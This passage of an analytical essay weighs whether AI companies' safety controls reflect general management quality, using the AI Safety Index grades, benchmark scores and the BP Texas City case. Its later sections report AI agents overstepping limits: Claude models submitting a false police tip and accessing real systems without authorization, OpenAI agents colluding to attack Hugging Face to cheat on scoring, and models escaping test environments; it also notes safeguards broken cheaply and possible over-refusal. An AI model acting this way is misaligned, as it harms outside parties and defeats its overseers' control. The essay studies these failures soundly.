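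The outcome data are even weaker. In EY's survey, 99% of companies reported financial losses from AI-related risks, whereas about 8% of organizations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI incident. Much of this difference comes from the definitions, since EY counted problems such as failing to comply with regulations or missing sustainability goals. A study that used EY's measure of harm could easily reach a different conclusion from one that used McKinsey's.

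Repeating a survey helps only if the same firms answer again. In McKinsey's survey, average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year while the share of organizations with incidents did not change. This does not show that controls are useless, because the later survey had fewer respondents and covered an extra area, the governance of AI agents. Firms were also using AI more, so a constant share might even be an improvement. Stanford HAI, which ran the survey with McKinsey, reports that among organizations with any incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, but in samples this small that is a change from about 18 organizations to about 20.

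### Designs that could separate the two views

A better study would follow the same firms for several years and record when each control began to operate. Researchers could then compare each firm with its own past. They should also look at the years before a control was adopted, as the Danish researchers did, to see whether the firm was already safer or improving.

However, noise is a bigger problem for changes than for levels. Suppose that 25% of the variation in a management score is noise, that the noise is independent from year to year, and that firms' true management quality correlates at 0.9 from one year to the next. Noise would then make up about 77% of the variation in year-to-year changes. To reduce that share, a researcher would need to wait longer between surveys or interview more people at each firm.

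Interviewing more people also controls for individual respondents' optimism, provided that different people answer different questions. An operations manager could describe how the firm sets targets and fixes problems, a security engineer could describe incident response, and a junior employee could say what happens to people who report a danger. If the operations manager's answers still predicted the engineer's, one person's optimism could not explain the link. Interviewers could also ask for dated evidence, such as the log of the last incident drill. Colleagues may still share the firm's official optimism, so documents and outside records would be useful even with many informants.

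Perhaps the easiest improvement is to add an outcome that spending on AI safety should not affect, such as how often a firm pays its suppliers on time. In the earlier example, the control's true effect on safety is 0.1 and the naive estimate is 0.4. If management affects prompt payment as strongly as it affects safety, firms one standard deviation higher on the control will score 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 higher on prompt payment. The control cannot have caused that difference, so 0.3 is an estimate of the bias. Subtracting it from the naive estimate gives the true effect of 0.1, without requiring a measure of management.

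The result of the subtraction depends on the assumption behind it. If management's effect on prompt payment were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the analyst would subtract only 0.18 and be left with 0.22. She would do better to use several such outcomes, including ordinary software failures and delays in products without AI, and see how much the answer varies. If the one-factor view is right, AI safety controls should predict all of these outcomes almost as well as they predict AI incidents.

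Profits and sales are less suitable, because safety controls might improve them. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, a study of 211 American manufacturers, linked certification to better safety, sales growth, profitability and labor productivity, according to a summary by Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues. Greater safety may have improved the factories' performance, or factories that already performed better may have been more likely to get certified. EY's association between monitoring and cost savings could be explained in the same two ways.

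A study that combined these features would be affordable. If each interview cost about $400, as in the World Management Survey, interviewing four people at each of 300 firms twice would cost about $960,000, plus the cost of collecting the outcomes. The design would be hard to apply to frontier developers. With only twelve companies, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so researchers would usually fail to detect a true correlation of 0.4. Following each of these companies closely over time is more promising than comparing them all at once.

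## Reading the published grades of AI developers

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year, grading many of the same companies on similar practices each time. No other public source covers so many safety controls at so many frontier developers. The grades have a very strong common factor, but it is much less clear that this factor is management quality.

### How the panel grades

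For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outside experts test a model before release. It used public material, such as benchmark scores and news stories, and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies replied to.

Seven experts on AI and its governance then gave the companies letter grades in six domains:

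- Risk Assessment covers tests of a company's main models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders take part.
- Current Harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks covers published policies for managing severe risks.
- Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
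- Information Sharing covers openness about models and risks, voluntary commitments, and the company's position on regulation.

Not every expert graded every domain, and the experts chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It does not publish the individual experts' grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
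|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
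| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

### One factor or one gap?

The institute doesn't publish correlations between the domains, so the ones below were calculated from its letter grades. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

The average correlation across the 15 pairs of domains is 0.85. The first principal component has an eigenvalue of 5.29 out of 6, so it explains 88% of the variance. Current Harms correlates least with the other domains, from 0.60 (Risk Assessment) to 0.79 (Information Sharing). Every other pair of domains correlates at 0.85 or more.

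The same three companies lead in all six domains. If the domains were unrelated, the chance of this would be about one in four billion, so the companies clearly differ in something that affects every domain.

But most of the common factor is a single gap between the top three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the other six. Whether a company is in the top three explains, on average, 79% of the variance in a domain's grades, and 98% in Existential Safety. So any trait that the top three share and the others lack would fit the grades nearly as well as management quality does.

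The other six companies all have an F in Existential Safety, so that domain's correlations can't be calculated for them. Among these six, Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Governance and Information Sharing still correlate with one another at between 0.68 and 0.98, but their correlations with Current Harms fall to between −0.33 and 0.28. Current Harms comes closest to measuring outcomes, so this could mean that safety practices share a factor that has little to do with results.

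Six companies are far too few to establish that. Meta has the best or equal best grade of the six in all four of the domains that still correlate. Without Meta, the correlation between Risk Assessment and Governance falls from 0.68 to −0.25. Even with all nine companies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.60 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. With six, the interval for a correlation of 0.28 runs from about −0.7 to 0.9. (These intervals treat the companies as a random sample of developers, which they are not.)

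The letters also leave out some differences between companies. The institute appears to round down, since OpenAI's 2.28 earns a C and a C+ starts at 2.3, so an F can stand for any score below 0.7. Mistral's letters average 0.12 points, but its published score is 0.33, so its Fs can't all be zeros. Some companies with the same letter in Existential Safety may therefore have different scores.

### What else could produce the common factor

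Disclosure is one obvious possible explanation for the correlations between grades. Information Sharing, the domain that most directly grades openness, has the highest average correlation with the other five, at 0.92, as we would expect if the experts were largely grading how much each company publishes. The index also leaves out some important controls because companies keep them secret. For example, the institute can't judge how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely reveal it.

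The survey may widen the gap. The five companies that replied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five overall. Replying helps a company because its answers become evidence in several domains and because replying is one of the indicators for Information Sharing. But the benefit can't be very large in every case, since Z.ai replied and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not reply and scored 0.87.

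Some facts count toward more than one grade. Signing the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit is an indicator under Information Sharing, and companies without a safety framework also got some credit under Safety Frameworks for signing such commitments. Military work is an indicator under Current Harms, and reviewers also mentioned employees' dissent over military contracts when they graded Google DeepMind's governance. These overlaps create correlations between grades even if the reviewers are perfectly fair.

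A halo effect could also raise the correlations between grades. The experts knew which company they were grading, and each could give more weight to the indicators on which a favored company did well. Suppose that real practices in any two domains correlate at 0.7, and that half of the variation in each grade comes from an overall impression of the company that is unrelated to those practices. The grades will then correlate at 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.85, as they do in the index. So a halo effect would have to be quite strong to raise a correlation of 0.7 to the observed level, and it could produce the entire correlation only if the grades mostly reflected overall impressions.

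Research on sustainability ratings suggests that this kind of bias can affect professional raters too. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues. They attributed 56% of the agencies' disagreement to measuring the same categories differently, 38% to covering different categories, and 6% to weighting categories differently. They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a firm influences the scores it gives that firm in specific categories.

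They could detect this because several agencies had rated the same firms. Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can run the same check on the AI Safety Index, because the individual grades are confidential. The institute could do it without naming anyone, by comparing how strongly grades in two domains correlate when the same expert gives both and when different experts do. If the first correlation were 0.9 and the second 0.7, individual experts' impressions would probably explain the difference. However, experts who have read the same news stories may share an impression of a company, which this comparison would not detect.

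### Size, country, capability and commitment

Company size doesn't explain the ranking well. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba are all much larger than Anthropic, but none of their AI businesses received a better overall grade. Meta and Alibaba run some of the world's biggest online services, which must take considerable organizational competence, yet Meta got a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. These grades could still fit the one-factor view if the companies' AI teams are less well run than the rest of the company, but nobody has published management scores that would show whether they are.

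A company's home country predicts its grade better. The top four companies all belong to American groups, while the three Chinese companies and Mistral, which is French, are in the bottom five. But xAI is American and failed. Part of the reason for the Chinese companies' lower grades may also be what the index measures. The institute explains that Chinese developers operate under more binding rules and may have less reason to make voluntary commitments. It gave the experts a summary of Chinese law to help them allow for this.

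A law can lead companies to adopt a safety control, as with watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that others can identify it. China requires providers to label such content, and the index lists all three Chinese companies as complying through that requirement. It found no text watermarking at Anthropic, the overall leader. This seems to support the view that safety capability is separable from general competence, although the evidence is mainly that China has and enforces the rule, not that each company's labels work well.

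Model capability is harder to rule out as an explanation for the grades. The three companies with the highest grades also make the strongest public models. A company with a weaker model has less reason to test whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, and probably has less money for testing. When the institute chose the companies, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the leaderboard the institute consulted, although DeepSeek released a new model soon afterward. If capability drives the grades, some companies with low grades might introduce more controls as their models improve, without becoming better managed.

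Commitment to safety may be the most plausible alternative to management quality as an explanation for the grades, and the index partly measures it by design. One governance indicator covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Others cover its position on safety laws and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. A very well-managed company could score badly on all of these because its leaders disagree with the policies that earn high scores.

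xAI's entry helps to separate competence from commitment, because it suggests that the company can run a program for reporting flaws but has chosen not to use it for AI safety. xAI pays outsiders who report security flaws, and it usually assesses a report within about a day and resolves the problem within about three weeks. However, the program explicitly excludes model behavior and AI safety issues. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have offered up to $35,000 and $25,000 respectively for methods of getting past their models' safeguards.

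### Scores that the panel did not assign

The benchmark scores that the institute supplied to the experts offer a partial check on the halo effect. Computers and AI models did most of this scoring, so an expert's opinion of a company could not influence it. The table shows eight of the companies and omits Meta, because no scores were available for its main model. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

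| Company | Overall score | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
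| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful and biased answers. AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests in 314 categories of risk. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy, fairness and similar qualities. The collection from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) includes tests of lying under pressure and of harmful behavior in games.

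The ranking is quite different here. Alibaba Cloud has the best score on HELM Safety and Z.ai the best on AIR-Bench, though both have an overall grade of D−. On the CAIS tests, xAI does better than Google DeepMind.

We can correlate these scores with the panel's average grade for each company in the five domains other than Current Harms. The correlations are 0.63 for HELM Safety, 0.39 for AIR-Bench, 0.52 for TrustLLM and 0.73 for CAIS (with scores reversed so that higher is better). For the same eight companies, the panel's grade for Current Harms correlates with that average at 0.77, a higher correlation than for any of the four benchmarks.

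A halo effect would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove there is one. The domain also covers incidents, privacy and military use, and any single benchmark is a noisy measure of a model's safety. With eight companies, only a correlation above about 0.71 is statistically significant. Mistral also strongly affects the correlations because it came last on all four benchmarks. Without it, the correlation for AIR-Bench falls to 0.16.

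Two of Google DeepMind's scores also look wrong. Its HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out a score of zero on a test of social bias, while the other companies' averages include that test. Counting the zero would lower its average to 0.70 and the correlation for HELM Safety from 0.63 to 0.37. The zero is suspicious, because the test is multiple choice and guessing should score above zero. A likely cause is that the model gave its answers in a format that the scoring did not accept. Google DeepMind's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is lower than all four of the scores that supposedly make it up.

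A high benchmark score may not mean much either. Z.ai's model scored highest on AIR-Bench, which rewards refusal, but it may refuse too often, since it got only 0.46 on a part of HELM Safety that measures whether a model stays helpful when a request is harmless.

The CAIS result is weak evidence against capability as the main explanation for the common factor. The institute says these tests have low correlations with general capability, yet they match the panel's grades best. If capability alone produced the grades, we would expect these tests to match them worst. With so few companies, though, the order of the four correlations could easily be due to chance.

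Trying to break a model's safeguards provides a more demanding outcome measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each broken for less than $300.

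The panel had graded Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gave Google DeepMind the same C+ in Risk Assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, and placed it far above xAI overall. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a different task from stopping people from exploiting them, so the C+ could be right without showing that Google's safeguards were as strong as the other two companies'.

FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defenses that at least one developer already uses. If other companies can adopt those defenses, a lack of known solutions is not the main obstacle. A badly managed company could still struggle to put them in place, so the test does not show whether Google and xAI lacked competence or had other priorities.

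### What changed in a year

The one-factor view predicts that controls improve or decay together. The grades of the seven companies in both the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions are a rough test of that prediction. Each cell below gives the 2025 grade followed by the 2026 grade.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
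|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, C+ | B−, B− | C, B− | D, D+ | A−, B | A−, B+ |
| OpenAI | C, C+ | B, C | C, C+ | F, D+ | C−, C | B, B− |
| Google DeepMind | C−, C+ | C+, C | D+, C | D−, D | D, C− | B, B− |
| Meta | D, D+ | D+, D− | D+, C− | F, F | D−, D+ | D, D+ |
| xAI | F, D− | D+, F | D+, D | F, F | C−, F | C+, D |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) | F, F | D, C− | F, D− | F, F | D+, F | D, D |
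| DeepSeek | F, F | D−, D− | F, F | F, F | D+, F | F, D− |

The overall scores that the Future of Life Institute gave in 2025 correlate at 0.94 with the 2026 scores for the same companies, as one would expect if the scores reflected something that changes slowly.

The changes in individual domains look much less like a single trait. The average correlation between domains is only 0.04 for the points each company gained or lost, compared with 0.85 for the 2026 grades. Anthropic improved in Safety Frameworks but declined in Governance. xAI fell from a C− to an F in Governance but rose from an F to a D− in Risk Assessment. A strong halo effect should also have made the domains move together, because an expert who lost faith in a company would mark it down in every domain.

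The 0.04 supports only limited conclusions, because a change in a grade contains the errors of both editions, and rounding to letters adds more. The grading also changed. Only four of the seven experts on the 2026 panel had served in Summer 2025, and the number of indicators rose from 33 to 37. Lobbying on safety rules counted toward Governance in 2025, but its 2026 equivalent counts toward Information Sharing. The 2026 edition also added incidents and military use to Current Harms, which may help explain why OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all lost ground in that domain.

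In about half a year, between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. That is fast for a trait of a whole organization, especially when the panel had hardly changed. But the ranks overstate the change. In the winter edition, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all had a D and Alibaba Cloud had a D−, so a small gain or loss could move a company several places.

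Both moves also have specific reasons. Meta published a fuller safety framework, and the experts noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a change of leadership. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began. Its record on harm also got worse, with reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. New leaders can change both how well a company is managed and what it aims for, so Meta's rise fits either view. But its improvement followed safety decisions that the company could have made without reforming anything else.

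### Other scorecards

Agreement between two scorecards is convincing only if they were made independently. The nonprofit SaferAI rates companies' published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own Safety Frameworks domain, where its panel did only the grading. If both organizations ranked Anthropic first, that would mostly show that two groups of experts interpreted similar evidence similarly. The institute also drew on outside projects for its evidence on technical research and whistleblowing. Reusing evidence avoids duplicate work, but treating the scorecards as independent would exaggerate how much is known.

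The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford started in 2023, is more useful as a comparison because it mainly measures what developers disclose. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum that it covered, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

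This complicates the idea that the AI Safety Index simply measures openness. Companies that publish a lot about dangerous capabilities can still be secretive about data, so openness may be several separate decisions. It also shows how much a ranking depends on what the raters ask. IBM isn't in the AI Safety Index, so we can't infer from its transparency score how the panel would have judged its safety.

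### Using the grades

The domain scores on these scorecards are worth reading before the totals. Alibaba Cloud and xAI are only 0.22 points apart overall, but Alibaba Cloud is well ahead in Current Harms and xAI is ahead in Risk Assessment. A hospital choosing a chatbot and a regulator worried about biological weapons could reasonably prefer different companies. Sometimes even a domain score is too broad. For example, an employee with a danger to report would need to know both that Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well and that the experts marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing it.

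It also helps to separate outcomes from promises, and to check what kind of outcome a grade reflects. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. Those cases are serious, but a company with hundreds of millions of users will have more incidents than one with few, even if its product is equally safe. Benchmark scores don't depend on the number of users, though they miss many harms that occur in real use. When test results and a policy support different conclusions about the same danger, the test results should usually count for more, if the test used the model now on sale.

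Changes in a company's grade deserve as much attention as its rank, but only after the reader has checked what the graders changed. A grade may change because the company abandoned a control, because it didn't answer a survey, or because the index added an indicator. The individual indicators are the best place to look for changes. If a company has stopped letting outsiders test its models, that matters even if its overall grade hasn't changed.

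## Where competence and safety come apart

A company needs the ability to carry out a safety control well, which comes from its people, tools and routines. It must also be willing to spend money and staff time on the control, delay releases and lose sales. General competence supplies much of the ability but not necessarily any of the willingness, which is the best argument for the separable view.

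Suppose every firm has an ability score and a willingness score between 0 and 10, and a safety control works only as well as the lower of the two. A firm that could test its models at level 9 but will pay only for level 3 gets level 3, and better management would not change that. If the two scores are unrelated across firms and all values are equally common, willingness is the lower score at half of the firms. The quality of the control still correlates with ability at 0.61, so an analyst could find a strong link between competence and safety even though more competence would not improve the control at half of the firms.

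The correlation between controls is no better a guide. Even if firms' willingness to pay for one control is unrelated to their willingness to pay for another, any two controls will still correlate at 0.4 because both depend on ability.

### How good incentives can reduce safety

In this example competence is sometimes useless but never harmful. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, developed a model in which it can do harm. An employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure some better than others. A bonus for the more measurable tasks makes the employee work harder overall, but it also draws effort away from the other tasks because attention is limited.

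Take a plant manager who divides her effort between production, *p*, which head office can measure, and preventing explosions, *s*, which it can't. She takes pride in both tasks, and a unit of effort on either is worth 6 to her. She also gets a bonus of *b* for each unit of production effort. She chooses *p* and *s* to maximize

(6 + *b*)*p* + 6*s* − ½(*p*² + *s*²) − ½*ps*

The squared terms mean that each task gets more tiring the more of it she does. The last term means that work on one task makes the other more tiring too. Her best choice satisfies *p* + ½*s* = 6 + *b* and *s* + ½*p* = 6, which gives these results:

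| Bonus | Production effort | Prevention effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With a bonus of 3, she works harder than before and the plant produces more, but prevention falls by half.

The owners may be content with that. Suppose a unit of production effort earns the company $1 million, and a unit of prevention avoids $3 million in expected accident losses, of which only $1 million would fall on the company. Leaving aside the manager's pay, with a bonus of 3 the company gains $4 million from production and loses $2 million to accidents. That leaves the company $2 million better off and workers and neighbors $4 million worse off.

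The plant with the bonus would also tend to do better on the World Management Survey, which scores plants higher for close monitoring and promotion based on performance. So a plant that is better run by economists' measures can be more dangerous. Good management might also make each unit of prevention more effective, but it would have to double the effect just to restore the original level of safety.

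Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why an employer may prefer a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and employees respond strongly to bonuses. An employer that can't measure an essential part of the job may do better not to pay bonuses for the rest.

This assumes that the tasks compete. If they helped each other, as they might when an orderly plant runs faster and has clear emergency exits, the last term would be +½*ps*. The same bonus of 3 would then raise prevention from 12 to 14, roughly what we would expect on the one-factor view. AI companies probably have tasks of both kinds. A good log of failures helps engineers fix the product and make it safer, while three more weeks of testing can delay a launch.

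### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP commissioned and paid for an outside review after an urgent recommendation from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former Secretary of State James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries.

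The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including people outside the refinery. Process safety depends on different work, such as inspecting pipes for corrosion and testing alarms.

BP had many of the practices that management researchers look for. It turned company plans into targets for each unit and gave its managers yearly performance contracts, with goals that were meant to be high but reachable. Its refinery bonuses typically depended 30% on safety, 40% on business results and 30% on goals specific to the site. A plant manager's target bonus was 40% of base pay, so safety was worth about 12% of base pay.

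But BP mainly used injury rates to judge process safety. Those rates had improved significantly, and the panel found that BP had mistaken the improvement for a sign that explosion risks were under control, which gave it "a false sense of confidence." If the safety part of the bonus relied on the same figures, BP was rewarding reductions in injuries, which are easy to count, possibly at the expense of preventing explosions.

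Good injury figures hid weak control of explosion risk, but not completely. Texas City had already had two other fatal incidents in 2004. BP also tracked some measures of process safety, though the panel concluded that BP did not understand or accept what they implied. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that executives in London had seen audits of the refinery's problems, and that in 2004 BP had challenged its refineries to cut another 25% from the next year's budgets.

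So it is disputed how much of the failure was due to a lack of willingness. The board's final report, quoted in Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*, found that cost-cutting by BP and Amoco, the previous owner, had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe." The Baker Panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, and it had been instructed not to look for the cause of the accident.

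Defenders of the one-factor view can also point to much ordinary bad management in the panel's findings. Audits kept finding the same problems, inspections were overdue, and plant managers changed too often. Head office overloaded the refineries with new initiatives. It also combined their data in reports to senior executives, who did not see separate figures for each refinery. A firm that monitors problems without fixing them would lose points on the World Management Survey.

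However, the same company had what the panel called a "relatively effective" system for personal safety. General incompetence should have damaged both kinds of safety. A more likely explanation is that BP could manage a hazard well when its leaders understood it, measured it and held people responsible for it, which they did for falls but not for explosions.

This is also a problem for the idea that all safety controls share a separate factor, such as commitment to safety. If they did, a company that worked hard to prevent injuries should have been good at preventing explosions too. One company can't establish how the two are correlated in general, but there is reason to expect the same split elsewhere, because injuries happen often enough for managers to learn from them every month and explosions are too rare for that. A refinery with a 2% chance of a major explosion each year has an 82%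 chance of getting through a decade without one. A refinery with half the risk has a 90% chance, so ten years without an explosion would hardly help anyone tell the two refineries apart.

Regulators can make the same mistake. The Chemical Safety Board found that the federal workplace safety agency had concentrated on sites with high injury rates and so had paid less attention to rare catastrophes. An AI developer could likewise get better at stopping its chatbot from giving harmful answers, which it can count every day, while learning little about whether its models would break out of a test environment.

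### Capable companies that chose less safety

xAI is probably the clearest AI example of high ability combined with low willingness. The company launched in 2023, and by its own account it built the first part of its Colossus data center in 122 days. By 2025 its Grok models were competing with the best in the world. Yet the Future of Life Institute, which gave xAI an F in 2026, found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team." It also found no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision whether to release a model.

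Writing such a procedure doesn't take much rare skill. The company would have to decide who can stop a release and on what evidence, and then accept the delays. A company that can build a giant data center in four months could surely do this if its leaders wanted to.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have safety staff or procedures that outsiders can't see. Second, a company can build quickly with money, talented engineers and very long hours even if it manages people badly and rarely fixes its routine problems. Without a management score for xAI, its case shows that a company can be good at engineering and weak on safety, but not quite that a well-managed company can be weak on safety, as the separable view requires.

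Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta provide better evidence, because they have the four highest grades and have weakened their pause pledges. Some now make their promise to stop at a danger threshold depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages severe risks.

A company needs some competence to keep such a promise, since it has to notice when it reaches a threshold, but it can weaken the promise without any. Pausing while rivals continued had probably become a bigger disadvantage.

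Whether this amounts to choosing less safety depends on what a pause would achieve. A company might sincerely believe that if it stopped, a less careful rival would build the same system a few months later. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of these offers require several companies in several countries to stop at the same time, on terms that outsiders can verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, neither a change in a company's beliefs about its rivals nor a change in its values is a change in how well it is managed.

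A company that weakens its promise to pause may still pause in practice. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes for about a month to the environments it uses for reinforcement learning, where models practice tasks and earn rewards. After a series of incidents that summer, it stopped using its riskier environments for several weeks. OpenAI has also slowed or paused some work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), though neither company is stopping. A company's willingness to pause can therefore vary from one decision to the next. Anthropic would accept a month's delay to fix a known problem but would no longer make an open-ended promise to stop.

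### Careful companies that slipped

Willingness without good execution isn't enough either. Anthropic has the highest safety grade of any developer and publishes unusually detailed accounts of its own failures. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, released on October 9, 2026, describes cases in which Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on outside servers, and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact."

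One of them involved the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a police site about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip. The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. But police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

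Part of this was a failure of execution, because someone overlooked a case when instructing the model and nobody noticed the result for weeks. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions," the company admits in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

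More serious incidents had the same mixture of causes. During cybersecurity tests run by an outside partner, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an error in the partner's setup had given it to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

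The problems in the same report can be roughly divided into those of skill, priority and unsolved science. Anthropic lacked skill when it relied on the setup of the test environment as almost its only defense, and when human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. Its priorities also mattered, because by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them and could have chosen to produce fewer. The scientific problem is that no developer knows how to train a model that reliably stops at an obstacle instead of finding a way around it.

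Anthropic appears to have cared about security in general. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and had paused most new product features. But the effort concentrated on Anthropic's own systems, and the company says it overlooked the risks in evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Like BP, Anthropic had worked hard on some hazards and overlooked another, although BP's neglect lasted much longer and killed people.

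OpenAI's most serious incident of the summer is harder to classify. In July 2026, some of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

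Better engineering might have kept the agents apart, since they communicated through a shared tool not designed to isolate users. But OpenAI has also reported that its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which even a very competent company can miss. The agents' behavior looks mostly like an unsolved scientific problem. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

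METR could not determine whether OpenAI had given safety too low a priority. Its study did not cover the company's investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report discloses any important removals. The best evidence would be internal, such as whether anyone had warned about the weak isolation and been told that fixing it would take too long.

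Similar failures at two differently run companies in the same summer suggest a shared technical problem or shared competitive pressure, neither of which is a matter of one firm's management. But an experiment at Anthropic partly supports the one-factor view. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. During its April freeze, Anthropic had found faults in over 10% of the environments it was using. Removing such faults is quality control, much like the textile mills' work on defects. As researchers learn which training conditions make models dangerous, some problems that are now scientifically unsolved should become matters of good management.

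### How far the exceptions count

All of these cases are compatible with the one-factor view. If management and safety correlated at 0.8 across firms and both followed bell curves, about 20% of firms would still be above average on one and below average on the other. In a random pair of firms, the better-managed one would also be less safe about 20% of the time. Nine companies form 36 pairs, so we would expect about seven such reversals among them.

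The choice of cases also exaggerates the exceptions. People study Texas City because it exploded, while well-run refineries without accidents don't get high-profile investigations. Cases like these can show how competence and safety sometimes diverge, but not how often.

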